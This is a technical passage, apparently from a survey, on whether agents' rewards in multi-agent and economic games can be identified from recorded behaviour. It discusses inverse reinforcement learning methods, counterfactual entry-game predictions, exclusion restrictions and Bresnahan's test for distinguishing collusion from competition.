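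In the new equilibrium, the models predict opposite changes in some outcomes. Under Model 1, outsiders challenge an incumbent less often, which makes monopoly more attractive. Incumbents then almost never leave, which discourages outsiders further. Because a monopoly is now more secure, entry into an empty market rises from 0.576 to 0.634 despite the higher cost. Under Model 2, an incumbent benefits from a new entrant, so less entry makes staying less attractive, and entry into an empty market falls to 0.516.

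A regulator worried about markets with no supplier would reach opposite conclusions about the higher entry cost depending on which model it used. An empty market currently has an 18% chance of staying empty for another period. The higher entry cost reduces this to about 13% under Model 1 and raises it to about 23% under Model 2.

The models also differ on whether an incumbent monopolist benefits from the higher entry cost. At a discount factor of 0.9, the higher cost would lower the monopolist's expected value by about 0.30 in both models if the rival's policy stayed the same. Once the rival adjusts, the net effect is a gain of about 0.16 in Model 1 and a loss of about 0.47 in Model 2.

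### Why the predictions diverge

To find the new equilibrium, the observer needs each firm's best response to a rival policy that is not in the data. The data determine an incumbent's average payoff from staying only for a rival that enters with probability 0.305. If that probability falls to 0.207, the average rises to 0.70 in Model 1 and falls to 0.31 in Model 2. The incumbent's response therefore depends on how its payoff varies with the rival's action, which cannot be recovered from the average.

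The new equilibrium of Model 1 is not an equilibrium of Model 2, so the difference in their predictions does not come from having several equilibria to choose from.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain this slightly differently. A firm's rival helps determine the next state, so when the rival changes its policy, the firm faces new transition probabilities, and such changes are unsafe according to the single-agent results. This does create ambiguity in dynamic games, but it does not cause these two models to disagree. The shaping term between them depends only on whether the firm was active, which the firm's own action determines, so the term cancels regardless of what the rival does. The models disagree only because the current payoff is averaged. The disagreement could therefore arise even in a game played once, whereas changed transitions do not affect a single agent's one-off decisions.

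### One example and a conjecture

Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that their 2021 theorems apply to games only if the partner's policy is given. For equilibria, the 2017 paper has one worked example, which proves that a change can be safe for a single agent but unsafe in a game. The paper also conjectures that all practically relevant counterfactuals in dynamic games of this kind are unidentified. One obstacle to a proof is that the single-agent conditions involve the transition probabilities each firm faces, which in a game are unknown until someone has solved for the new equilibrium.

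If rewards can take any form, a short argument supports much of the conjecture. Suppose a change in the game moves the partner's policy in some state from ν to ν′. Unless the two policies are the same, there are two partner actions, b and b′, whose probabilities change by different factors. For one of agent 1's own actions, add x/ν(b) to its reward when the partner plays b and subtract x/ν(b′) when the partner plays b′. The average under ν is the same as before, so the new reward still fits the data. Under ν′ the average changes by

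x [ν′(b)/ν(b) − ν′(b′)/ν(b′)],

which is not zero. Agent 1 therefore responds differently to ν′, and the equilibrium predicted from the first reward is not an equilibrium under the second.

In the duopoly, the outsider's entry probability falls from 0.305 to 0.207 under Model 1, so the bracket is 0.68 − 1.14 = −0.46. Since x can be any number, the incumbent's best response to the new entry rate could be almost anything. The argument fails if the partner's policy doesn't change, or if the observer has reason to rule out rewards of this kind. Liu and Lin point out that once an agent's payoffs are known up to a constant, its best response to any specified rival policy is identified.

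### Bounds on predictions

When the data allow many predictions, an analyst can report the whole range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to do this for a single agent. They search over all payoffs that fit the data and satisfy the analyst's assumptions, and find the lowest and highest values of the outcome of interest.

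They illustrate this with a simulated firm whose entry cost falls by 20%, one of the percentage changes that are unsafe. The true long-run effect is that the firm is active 6.4 percentage points less of the time, because cheap re-entry makes it more willing to leave. The bounds on this effect tighten as the analyst adds assumptions:

| Assumptions | Change in the probability of being active, in percentage points |
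|---|---|
| Variable profits are known, staying out pays zero, and fixed and entry costs are not negative | −12.35 to 0 |
| In addition, profits are higher in the better market state, and entering costs at least one period's profit but no more than expected lifetime profit | −12.35 to −3.41 |
| In addition, the scrap value is the same in both market states | −12.35 to −4.21 |

The second set of assumptions is enough to establish the sign, even though the payoffs remain unidentified. Bounds can also show which assumption a conclusion depends on. An earlier study of export subsidies found that subsidizing entry costs gives the lowest net return. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues confirm this ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values are the same in every state.

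Predictions in games require a further step because each payoff function may have several equilibria. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) collects the outcomes possible under each payoff function that fits the data, and proves that the resulting set of predictions is as narrow as the data and assumptions allow. The method takes the set of fitting payoff functions as given, so it is informative only if earlier assumptions have already made that set small. Starting from all twelve free dimensions of the duopoly, it would exclude very little.

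The observer can sometimes predict behavior without recovering payoffs. If the data cover many comparable markets, and entry already cost 0.25 more in some of them, firms' behavior in those markets serves as the prediction for the rest. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) proves that this works in static games if the policy changes only a part of the payoffs that all players can observe, the new value of that part lies within the range already in the data, and the way players settle on one of several equilibria stays the same. The paper also derives bounds for policies outside that range.

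Canen and Song applied the method to the Wright Amendment, a US law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field until its repeal in 2014. They used only data from before the repeal to predict which routes airlines would enter afterwards, and the predictions for Southwest and United matched their actual entry well.

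## Assumptions about the form of the reward

Most methods for inferring rewards in games narrow the feasible set by restricting the form of the reward. For example, they may assume that two agents have opposite rewards or that a reward depends only on the state. Some of these assumptions determine, before the observer sees any data, whether an agent will count as cooperative. Others leave that open but can be false even when the inferred reward fits the data perfectly.

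### Separable rewards

Suppose agent 1's reward is the sum of one part for its own action and one part for its partner's:

R1(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b).

Averaging this over the partner's actions gives f(s, a) plus the average of g, which is the same for every a. In a single decision, the log-odds of two actions therefore equal the difference in f divided by λ, whatever the partner does. The observer thus learns f up to a constant. The agent's choices give no information about g, because it is a partner-only term.

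With 10 states and 5 actions per agent, a separable reward has 90 unknowns instead of 250. The agent's policy still supplies 40 equations, so 50 dimensions remain free. Ten of them come from shaping, which affects f as it would for a single agent, and the other 40 come from g.

Separability is plausible when each agent's work is useful by itself, as in the helper game. It is false in the crate game, where lifting is useful only if the partner lifts too. An observer who assumed separability there would infer that robot 1 receives a reward of 0.81 for lifting whether or not its partner lifts, which fits robot 1's behavior exactly. In a single decision, the separable reward f(a) = λ ln μ(a) fits any soft policy μ, so the observer can never tell from the record that the assumption is wrong.

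Under separability, the agent may or may not be hostile, but its attitude to its partner's actions is captured entirely by g, which the observer cannot identify.

### Opposite rewards and shared rewards

The observer can learn about g by assuming a link between the two agents' rewards. The rewards are negatives of each other in a zero-sum game and identical in a team. Under either assumption, the other agent's choices provide evidence about agent 1's reward.

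Assuming shared rewards and assuming a zero-sum game can lead to opposite conclusions from the same record. In the helper game, with both temperatures at 1, agent 1 helps with log-odds of 2. Suppose its partner works with log-odds of 8, so the partner must gain 8 by working. When the partner works, agent 1 also gains 8 if the rewards are shared, but loses 8 if the game is zero-sum. Apart from a constant, the shared-reward assumption gives the team reward and the zero-sum assumption gives the hostile reward.

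This is not peculiar to the helper game. For any soft policies μ and ν in a single decision, both of these rewards fit:

- shared with the partner: R1(a, b) = λ ln μ(a) + λ ln ν(b)
- opposite to the partner's: R1(a, b) = λ ln μ(a) − λ ln ν(b)

Adding suitable shaping terms extends the construction to games with several states. Unless the observer restricts the rewards further, the record will be consistent with both assumptions, and the inferred sign will depend only on which assumption the observer chose.

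The zero-sum assumption is reasonable for chess, and often for an attacker and a defender, but it is riskier in business. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for zero-sum games and suggests applying it to pricing algorithms, which can learn to keep prices high without explicit coordination. Firms whose algorithms do this all gain from the high prices, and a zero-sum model would leave out that common interest. A shared reward is a natural assumption for robots that run the same program, but it does not help an observer who doubts that one of them is on the team.

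### Zero-sum rewards built from known features

Linking the rewards doesn't determine them. If the players have m and n actions, a zero-sum game has mn unknown payoffs. Liao and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that player 1's payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action:

Q(a, b) = θ₁φ₁(a, b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a, b).

The observer knows the features φ and wants the weights θ. If player 1 gives a soft best response, comparing each of its actions with action 1 gives

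Σ_b ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = λ ln[μ(a)/μ(1)] for a = 2, …, m.

Player 2 receives −Q, so its choices give

Σ_a μ(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −λ ln[ν(b)/ν(1)] for b = 2, …, n.

That makes (m − 1) + (n − 1) = m + n − 2 equations, all linear in θ. Their coefficients form a matrix with one row per equation and one column per feature. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when this matrix has rank d. Uniqueness therefore requires at least as many equations as features, but having that many does not guarantee it.

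For example, suppose an attacker picks one of two servers while a defender guards one of them. The attacker earns θ₁ or θ₂ for reaching an unguarded server and nothing if the defender is there. If the values are 3 and 1 and both temperatures are 1, the attacker picks server 1 about 51% of the time and the defender guards it about 74% of the time. An observer who knows only these frequencies and the temperature can write

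- from the attacker: 0.261θ₁ − 0.739θ₂ = 0.043
- from the defender: 0.511θ₁ − 0.489θ₂ = 1.043

and solve for θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1. The attacker's choices alone would not be enough. It hardly favors the more valuable server, because the defender usually guards it.

If the servers are equally valuable, both players choose at random, both equations reduce to θ₁ = θ₂, and the rank falls to 1. Any common value satisfies the equations, including a negative one, which would mean the attacker prefers to run into the defender.

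When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a confidence set instead of a single answer. It contains every θ that satisfies the estimated equations to within a tolerance and whose squared length is at most M. They shrink the tolerance in proportion to 1/N as the number of samples N grows, and the confidence set converges to the set of all feasible weights within the bound. The bound M is a further assumption. With M = 4 and two equally valuable servers, the servers' shared value can be anything from about −1.41 to 1.41, so the observer still doesn't know whether the attacker wants to break in.

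### Wrong features can fit perfectly

The result is reliable only if the list of features is correct. In the server example, the observer could instead assume that the attacker gets α for attacking server 1 and loses β whenever the defender guards server 1, whichever server the attacker chooses. These two features also have full rank, and α = 0.043 and β = 1.043 fit perfectly. Under this assumption, the attacker would be almost indifferent between attacking the two servers but would dislike server 1 being guarded.

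If there are more equations than features, the extra equations provide a check on the assumptions. If the two players have 4 and 6 actions and there are two features, there are eight equations for two unknowns, and most records would contradict a wrong list of features. A contradiction would not show whether the features, the zero-sum assumption or the choice rule was wrong. Some other lists of features could also remain possible after a good fit.

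The assumption that the reward features are known is most credible when the rules of the game define what counts, as in a sport with a fixed scoring system. It is less credible when the observer has to guess what an agent cares about. If the observer's list has no feature for the partner's welfare, for instance, the inferred reward cannot include goodwill or malice toward the partner.

### From one decision to a Markov game

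Liao and colleagues extend the method to zero-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the table of expected returns for each joint action replaces the payoff table. They assume these returns are linear in known features of the state and both actions, so every state gives m + n − 2 equations for the same d weights. Working backwards from the last step, the observer subtracts the discounted value of the next state from each return, which leaves the reward. The reward at a step is unique if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones.

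Shaping is absent only because the assumptions exclude it. Any part of the return that depends on the state alone cancels out of every equation, so the matrix can have full rank only if the features cannot express such a part.

The rank condition also conflicts with the paper's assumption that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Because probabilities sum to 1, some weighted sum of the features must equal 1 for every state and joint action. This constant cancels out of the equations, so the rank cannot exceed d − 1. If the rank is exactly d − 1, the reward at each step is still unique up to an additive constant, which cannot affect behavior when the number of steps is fixed.

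In practice the observer must also estimate the policies and transitions. The first version of the method needs enough visits to every state to estimate the policies there. A second version assumes that the policies have few parameters, so data from frequently visited states can inform estimates for rarely visited ones.

The experiments used simulated players, with 100 repetitions for each sample size. In the first game, one player had 4 actions and the other had 6, and there were two features. The estimated payoffs approached the true ones as the sample size N grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 joint actions, with the error falling roughly in proportion to 1/√N. The second game had six features and 6 actions per player. It gave ten equations, which was more than the number of weights, but these equations did not determine the weights. The estimated payoffs therefore did not converge to the true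 ones, although the equilibrium they implied still converged to the players' actual behavior.

The results for a Markov game with 4 states and 6 steps were similar. When the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the policy error fell by 66%, close to the 68% expected if error shrinks as 1/√N. The reward error fell by only 41%, from 2.46 to 1.44. Liao and colleagues conclude that the method is statistically consistent, but these figures do not show that the reward error goes to zero. An undetermined constant in the rewards could produce this pattern.

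### Estimating the temperature as well

Liao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) drops this assumption but keeps the zero-sum rewards and known features. Its equations have the form Xθ = λy, where the observer can compute the matrix X and the vector y from the policies. Ordinary least squares gives θ/λ. If θ is assumed to have length 1, then λ is 1 divided by the length of θ/λ, and multiplying θ/λ by λ gives θ. The answer is unique if X has rank d and the players do not both choose completely at random.

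One experiment used 10,000 samples from games with a true temperature of 2. Assuming a temperature of 1 gave an error of 0.50 in θ, and assuming 4 gave an error of 1.04. Estimating the temperature reduced the error to 0.12, slightly less than the 0.14 obtained with the true temperature. (The joint method has the advantage of knowing the exact length of θ.)

The large errors are mostly errors of scale. Halving the assumed temperature halves every weight, which is an error of 0.5 for a vector of length 1, and doubling it gives an error of 1. Assuming the wrong length does not harm estimates of the features' relative importance either. The paper varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true one and still recovered the direction of θ accurately. An observer who only wants the sign of a preference therefore does not need to know the temperature.

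However, this depends on the two players having the same temperature. If one player errs more than the other, its equations need a different multiplier. Using a single temperature for both players then distorts the relative weights too, and possibly their signs.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If agent 1's reward is a function R1(s) of the state alone, its partner's actions cannot affect the immediate reward, so the reward does not have to be averaged over them. This assumption also removes most of the shaping ambiguity. Two state-only rewards that fit the same soft policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). Since this difference cannot depend on the agent's action, every action in a given state must lead to the same average of Φ over next states. For example, if one action leads to the kitchen and another from the same state leads to the hall, Φ must have the same value in both rooms.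 When a chain of such choices links all the states, Φ is constant and the reward is unique up to a constant.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can give a unique answer that is still wrong. In the goal-state example, the agent went to the goal 65% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The state-only reward that fits this behavior gives the agent about 0.11 more per step at the goal than at the start. But the agent may have received 1 for entering the goal and nothing for staying there, which fits equally well. If the agent could leave the goal and enter it again, it would tend to stay under the first reward but keep leaving and coming back under the second.

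The assumption can also hide a reward that depends on the partner's actions. Suppose robot 1 receives a negative reward for the noise when its partner drills, and the partner drills only in the workshop. An observer who assumes a state-only reward will conclude that robot 1 receives a negative reward for being in the workshop. More data from this pair cannot correct the mistake, because a reward term that depends only on the partner's action has a fixed average in each state, so it acts like a reward for being in that state.

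MA-AIRL (Yu and colleagues, 2019) builds on a single-agent method for removing shaping. For each agent, it trains a classifier to distinguish expert behavior from a policy's behavior, while training the policy to make the two harder to distinguish. The classifier's score has the form g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the estimated reward and h absorbs shaping. Yu and colleagues note that in the single-agent case, under suitable assumptions, g and h recover the true reward and value function up to a constant. They do not prove this for games, and their own g depends on the agent's action as well as the state.

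They prove that their way of fitting the data is sound if the experts play a particular kind of equilibrium and it is unique. In this equilibrium, the agents take turns revising their actions, each giving a soft best response to the others' current actions, until the distribution of joint actions stops changing. With enough data, fitting each agent's choices given the others' actions then leads to the same parameters as fitting the joint behavior. Two rewards that imply the same behavior fit equally well, so the theorem does not establish that the true reward is the only candidate.

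The choice of equilibrium also affects what someone would infer from the data. If agents responded to each other's current actions, the data would show how each agent's incentives varied with its partner's action. In the crate game with one attempt, however, the robots move simultaneously, so robot 1 lifts 90% of the time whether or not its partner lifts. Someone who assumed that the robots respond to each other's current actions would infer that lifting is worth 0.81 to robot 1 in both cases, even if robot 1 is actually rewarded for delivering the crate.

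Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, using 200 expert episodes of 50 steps each. In the competitive task, one agent tried to reach a landmark while an adversary tried to work out which one and block it. The learned rewards for the two agents correlated with the true ones at 0.72 and 0.67, compared with 0.50 and 0.39 for an earlier imitation method. In the cooperative tasks, the rewards learned for different agents correlated strongly with each other, although the method had no information that the agents were cooperating.

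This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method can detect cooperation in general, because the correlations depend on which behavior they cover. In the helper game, if the partner always works, a reward of 2 for helping and 0 otherwise correlates perfectly with both the team reward and the hostile reward across recorded play.

### A representative reward instead of the true one

In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that each agent's reward depends on the state the agent arrives in, and look for one representative reward compatible with the behavior. They do not claim to recover a unique true reward, and they cite Freihaut and Ramponi's work on why this is impossible without further assumptions.

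Their method learns a set of features of the arrival state and a weight on each feature for each agent. It also predicts the discounted total of every feature after each of the agent's own actions, averaged over the other agents' likely actions. It fits the weights so that recorded actions score higher than the alternatives. The method needs only a fixed set of recordings, without a simulator or known transition probabilities, so it is suitable for studying animals.

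Zhang and colleagues point out that if the next state records what everyone did, an arrival-state reward can represent any payoffs, including those of the prisoner's dilemma. In that case, assuming arrival-state rewards doesn't rule out any payoffs. In the helper game, four outcome states would have four unknown rewards, and the agent's choices would still give one equation.

Zhang and colleagues report that the rewards their method recovered correlated more strongly with the true rewards than MA-AIRL's did in three simulated games with discrete actions. With continuous actions, the average correlation was 0.83 in a cooperative task. In a competitive task, it was 0.72 for the agent heading for a landmark but only 0.34 for the adversary pushing that agent away.

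In another game, Gems, each agent earned 1 for a gem of its own color, and both earned 6 for collecting a purple gem together. Half of the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half were fully competitive, even though the agents' rewards were the same throughout. MA-AIRL reproduced only the competitive behavior and averaged 0.52 per agent. MA-UITD reproduced both and averaged 2.95, compared with 3.58 for the experts.

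The researchers also applied the method to pairs of mice that had to go to the same reward zone together to be fed. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on location, while the followers' rose sharply when the other mouse was close. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the followers were motivated to stay near the leaders.

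That may be right, but it depends on which features they allowed in the reward. To make the problem manageable, they restricted the reward to separate terms for each mouse's position and the distance between the two. No term represents both mice being in the same reward zone, which is what produced food. A short distance is the closest substitute, so some of the followers' apparent liking for company could be a liking for food. The comparison also covered only five pairs.

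### Assuming a solution concept

An observer can also restrict the agents' rewards by assuming that they are playing a particular kind of equilibrium. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) work out the consequences for five solution concepts. Three of them show how much the choice matters. Suppose the observer of the helper game sees that the agent always helps and its partner always works.

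| Assumed concept | Requirement | Team reward fits? | Hostile reward fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither agent would lose if the other changed its action | No | Yes |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which both agents get their highest possible reward | Yes | No |
| Cooperative strategy | The joint action gives the highest total reward | Yes | Yes, if the partner's reward makes up for it |

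The partner's recorded action must be the worst one for the agent under an adversarial equilibrium and the best one under a coordination equilibrium. The assumed equilibrium concept therefore determines whether the agent's inferred reward favors the partner's action.

The assumption that two agents follow a cooperative strategy, meaning that they act to maximize their total reward, restricts only the sum of their rewards. For example, if the agent has the hostile reward and the partner's reward is twice the team reward, the total is still highest when the agent helps and the partner works. An observer could therefore be right that the agents maximize their total reward without knowing how either of them values the outcome.

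For these three concepts, Lin and colleagues choose the remaining reward closest to the mean of a normal prior. If that mean is zero, the result is the zero reward, which satisfies all the requirements. If the prior mean for the agent is instead the team reward, with equal and independent variances, the method returns the team reward unchanged under a coordination equilibrium. Under an adversarial equilibrium, with the same data and prior, it returns 6.67 when at least one of the two agents contributes and 0 when neither does, so an agent that contributes gets the same reward whether or not its partner does.

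Lin and colleagues say the observer must know the solution concept, because actions alone do not reveal it. They suggest a cooperative strategy for a basketball team that maximizes its total points, and an adversarial equilibrium for two power suppliers competing in a local market. Such background knowledge can be sound, but any conclusion about whether the agents are friends or rivals then comes from that knowledge.

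### Games with few unknowns

In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) start by holding all but one agent at their recorded policies and applying a single-agent method to the remaining one. They repeat this for every agent. They prove that the recorded play is then an approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards, without assuming that the game has only one equilibrium.

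Fu and colleagues also find that rewards learned in this way can produce undesirable behavior when the other players change. This happens because the single-agent method recovers only a reward averaged over the recorded partner's actions, as the central equation shows. They therefore introduce a formal measure of how well a learned reward captures the game, and look for games in which the reward is unique. Auctions are their main practical example.

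A simple auction shows how the rules can remove most of the unknowns. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so a bidder that values the item at v gets v minus its bid if it wins and nothing if it loses. Against its recorded rivals, a bid of 1 wins 30% of the time and a bid of 2 wins 60% of the time. If the bidder has a temperature of 1 and chooses the higher bid about 65% of the time, the log-odds are 0.6, so

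0.6(v − 2) − 0.3(v − 1) = 0.6,

which gives v = 5. The observer can now predict how the bidder would respond to other rivals. If a bid of 1 won half the time, for example, it would be worth 2.0, and the bidder would prefer it to a bid of 2, which is worth 1.8.

The answer is unique because the observer has assumed that the bidder doesn't care who wins if it loses. Suppose instead that it also loses c whenever a rival wins. If its bid x wins with probability p, its expected reward is

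p(v − x) − (1 − p)c = p(v + c − x) − c.

Its bids therefore reveal only v + c. An indifferent bidder that values the item at 5 bids exactly like a spiteful one that values it at 4 and loses 1 when a rival wins, or a friendly one that values it at 6 and gains 1 when a rival wins. Changing the rivals' bids would not help tell the three apart. Indifference is a reasonable assumption for strangers bidding on a painting, but less so for two phone companies bidding on radio spectrum, since each might pay extra to keep it from the other.

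## Observing the agent with other partners and in other environments

Recordings of an agent with one partner reveal only its rewards averaged over that partner's actions. A partner who acts differently changes the weights in that average, so recordings with both partners can distinguish reward functions that neither set of recordings can distinguish alone.

### A second partner in the door game

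In the door game, two robots carrying a table each choose a door. With a partner that goes left 80% of the time, robot 1 goes left 77% of the time whether it has the team reward or the hostile one. Suppose the observer also has recordings of robot 1 with a partner that goes left half the time. A cooperative robot 1 then has no reason to prefer either door, so it goes left half the time. A hostile robot 1 averages a reward of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 7 = 3 for going left and −3 for going right, so its log-odds of going left are 6 and it goes left 99.8% of the time.

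The observer can also recover the payoff differences. Let x be how much more robot 1 gets from left than from right when its partner goes left, and let y be the same difference when its partner goes right. At a temperature of 1, the recordings with the two partners give

- partner goes left 80% of the time: 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.2
- partner goes left 50% of the time: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0 if robot 1 is cooperative, or 6 if it is hostile.

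| Robot 1 | x (partner goes left) | y (partner goes right) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2 | −2 |
| Hostile | −2 | 14 |

The cooperative robot prefers to match its partner and the hostile one prefers not to. The observer can tell these preferences apart without knowing the temperature, as long as the temperature is the same with both partners.

Even a small change in the partner's behavior distinguishes the two rewards in principle. If the new partner goes left with probability p, the hostile robot's log-odds of going left exceed the cooperative robot's by 20 × (0.8 − p). At p = 0.75, the cooperative robot goes left 73% of the time and the hostile one 88%. As the partner goes left less often, the cooperative robot also goes left less often, while the hostile one goes left more often.

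But similar partners are much less useful when the record is limited. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (0.8 − p)(x − y), so solving for x − y divides any error in the measured log-odds by 0.8 − p. A partner that goes left 79% of the time would multiply the error by 100.

### How many partners are enough?

The same method works for a single decision with any number of actions. If agent 1 plays μₖ against partner policy νₖ, then for any two of its actions a and a′,

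Σ_b νₖ(b) [R1(a, b) − R1(a′, b)] = λ ln[μₖ(a)/μₖ(a′)].

Each partner policy adds one equation for the same |B| unknown differences. The observer can solve for them with |B| linearly independent partner policies, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For example, a partner who acts like Alice half the time and like Bob the other half adds no information to recordings with Alice and Bob. With several partners, b is their joint action, so the required number of policies grows quickly. An agent with four partners who have five actions each would have to face 5⁴ = 625 linearly independent joint policies.

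These equations contain only differences between the agent's own actions, so they determine its reward up to a term that depends only on the partner. In the helper game, the team reward and the hostile reward differ by such a term. If the game is a single decision, the two rewards cannot be distinguished, however many partners the agent is observed with.

In a Markov game, the agent also considers the future, which may be worth more with one partner than with another. Each partner policy therefore brings its own unknown value function Vₖ:

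Σ_b νₖ(b | s) R1(s, a, b) = λ ln μₖ(a | s) + Vₖ(s) − γE[Vₖ(s′) | s, a, νₖ].

Each partner adds |S||A| equations and |S| unknowns, so it removes at most |S|(|A| − 1) free dimensions. Observing more partners cannot rule out potential shaping, because all the equations still hold after adding a shaping term with potential Φ to R1 and subtracting Φ from every Vₖ.

In the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions per agent, one partner leaves 210 free dimensions. Each further partner removes at most 40, so reaching the 10 dimensions of shaping takes at least six partners in total. If the ten states were unrelated one-off decisions, five partners would determine everything that choices can reveal, but 50 dimensions of partner-only terms would remain.

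A Markov game can reveal more if the agent can influence what its partner does later, as in the repeated helper game. Suppose γ = 0.9, one partner ignores help, and another is 25 percentage points more likely to work after receiving it. The cooperative and hostile agents both help the first partner 88% of the time. Helping the second partner is worth 0.9 × 8 × 0.25 = 1.8 more to the cooperative agent and 1.8 less to the hostile one, so the cooperative agent helps that partner 98% of the time and the hostile agent 55%.

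### Exclusion restrictions

Economists can seldom choose a firm's competitors, so they look for a variable that changes the rivals' behavior but does not enter the firm's own payoff. The assumption that a variable has this property is called an exclusion restriction. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2015), in *Identification and Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of a Dynamic Discrete Game*, give the example of a retail chain's distance to its own distribution center, which affects its costs but not those of a competing chain. A rival's distance from the construction site serves the same purpose in bidding for highway contracts.

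Suppose a rival chain opens a store in 80% of the towns near its distribution center and in 30% of distant towns. Chain 1 opens in 40% of the near towns and 75% of the distant ones, so at a temperature of 1 its log-odds are about −0.4 and 1.1. Assume that staying out pays nothing, and write u for chain 1's payoff when both chains open and v for its payoff when it opens alone. Then

- near towns: 0.8u + 0.2v = −0.4
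- distant towns: 0.3u + 0.7v = 1.1

and the solution is u = −1 and v = 2. Chain 1 profits from a town that it has to itself and loses money when it has to share.

The general requirement is the same as for partner policies. For each value of the agent's own variables, the excluded variables must produce as many linearly independent rival policies as there are joint actions of the rivals. Bajari and colleagues point out that an analyst can check this rank condition from the observed choice frequencies.

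The exclusion restriction is harder to check. Suppose the rival's presence makes no difference to chain 1, but wages are higher near the rival's distribution center, so that a store is worth −0.4 there and 1.1 elsewhere. Chain 1 would open as often as before, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that competition hurts it. The analyst could test the restriction using towns at a third distance. If the rival opens in 55% of them, the estimated payoffs predict that chain 1 opens in 59%.

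For dynamic games, Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2008), in *Asymptotic least squares estimators for dynamic games*, derived a system of equations for equilibria with finitely many actions and used it to find conditions for identification. Bajari and colleagues also allow continuous state variables. In their approach, the rival's distance is part of the state, so there is only one value function to find. They find it by assuming that one action, such as staying out, always pays zero. For that action the central equation becomes

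V(s) = −λ ln μ(out | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, out, ν],

which has exactly one solution if the observer knows γ and λ. The solution determines every average payoff, and the exclusion restriction then separates each average into its parts.

The zero-payoff assumption removes both shaping and partner-only terms. It is often reasonable for a firm that is out of the market, but in the helper game it would decide by assumption whether the agent has goodwill toward its partner. An observer who assumed that the agent gets zero reward for idling, whatever its partner does, would infer a reward of 2 for helping under both the team reward and the hostile reward, so the inferred reward would leave out the agent's liking or dislike for its partner's work.

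### Recordings that mix several equilibria

The same agents may also settle on different equilibria in different places. With the team reward, the pair in the door game has one equilibrium in which both robots favor the left-hand door and another in which both favor the right-hand door equally strongly. If identical pairs use the left-hand equilibrium in some buildings and the right-hand one in others, the observer gets a second partner policy without needing a new partner. The two equations, 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.2 and 0.2x + 0.8y = −1.2, give x = 2 and y = −2.

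An observer who pools data from both kinds of building loses this information. If the two kinds are equally common, each robot goes left half the time overall, which would also fit a robot that doesn't care where it goes. The joint actions still contain a clue, because the robots steer the same way 66% of the time, while two robots choosing independently at those rates would do so 50% of the time.

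Separating the equilibria is easy with a long record from each building, but economists often see only one decision per market. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, examine when decisions pooled across markets are enough. They are not enough with two players, however many actions the players have. If each has two actions, their joint choices give three independent frequencies, but a mixture of two equilibria has five unknowns: four choice probabilities and the share of markets in each equilibrium. Three players with two actions each give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, and the solution is then unique except in special cases, apart from which equilibrium gets which label. With five such players, up to four equilibria can be separated.

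Correlated actions do not prove that there are several equilibria. The robots' actions could also be correlated because their payoffs depend on a sign on one of the doors, which both robots see but the recording leaves out. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that an exclusion restriction can help distinguish these explanations. The observer sorts the data into groups, recovers the payoffs in each group and checks whether they are the same. If they are, the groups differ only in which equilibrium the players chose.

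But the observer has to match groups correctly across different values of the excluded variable. In one of Aguirregabiria and Mira's numerical examples, a player truly earns 6 for acting when neither of the other two players acts and −1 when both do. Matching the groups incorrectly for half the values changes the estimates to −15.1 and −4.1, so the other players' actions appear to raise the player's payoff from acting when they actually lower it. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove that the observer can avoid the matching problem if the hidden variable averages to zero and adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever the other players do.

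### Collusion or competition?

Antitrust economists face a related question when they want to know whether firms compete or act as a cartel. They may see only the industry's price and total quantity, not costs. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed which changes in demand make it possible to distinguish competition from a cartel.

Let the price be P = A − sQ, where Q is the quantity sold, A the intercept and s the slope. A competitive industry produces until the price equals marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. A cartel takes into account that selling more lowers the price of every unit, so it stops when A − 2sQ equals marginal cost. Suppose the competitive industry's marginal cost is 2 + Q and the cartel's is always 2.

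| Demand | Competitive industry | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| P = 10 − Q | Q = 4, P = 6 | Q = 4, P = 6 |
| P = 14 − Q | Q = 6, P = 8 | Q = 6, P = 8 |
| P = 8 − Q/2 | Q = 4, P = 6 | Q = 6, P = 5 |

Raising A from 10 to 14 shifts demand without changing its slope, and the two industries respond identically, so the economist cannot tell a competitive industry with rising marginal costs from a cartel restricting output. In the last row, demand rotates around the original point, where Q = 4 and P = 6. The competitive industry stays there because price still equals marginal cost, but the cartel produces more because extra sales now lower the price by less. Bresnahan suggests that the price of a substitute product could change the slope in this way.

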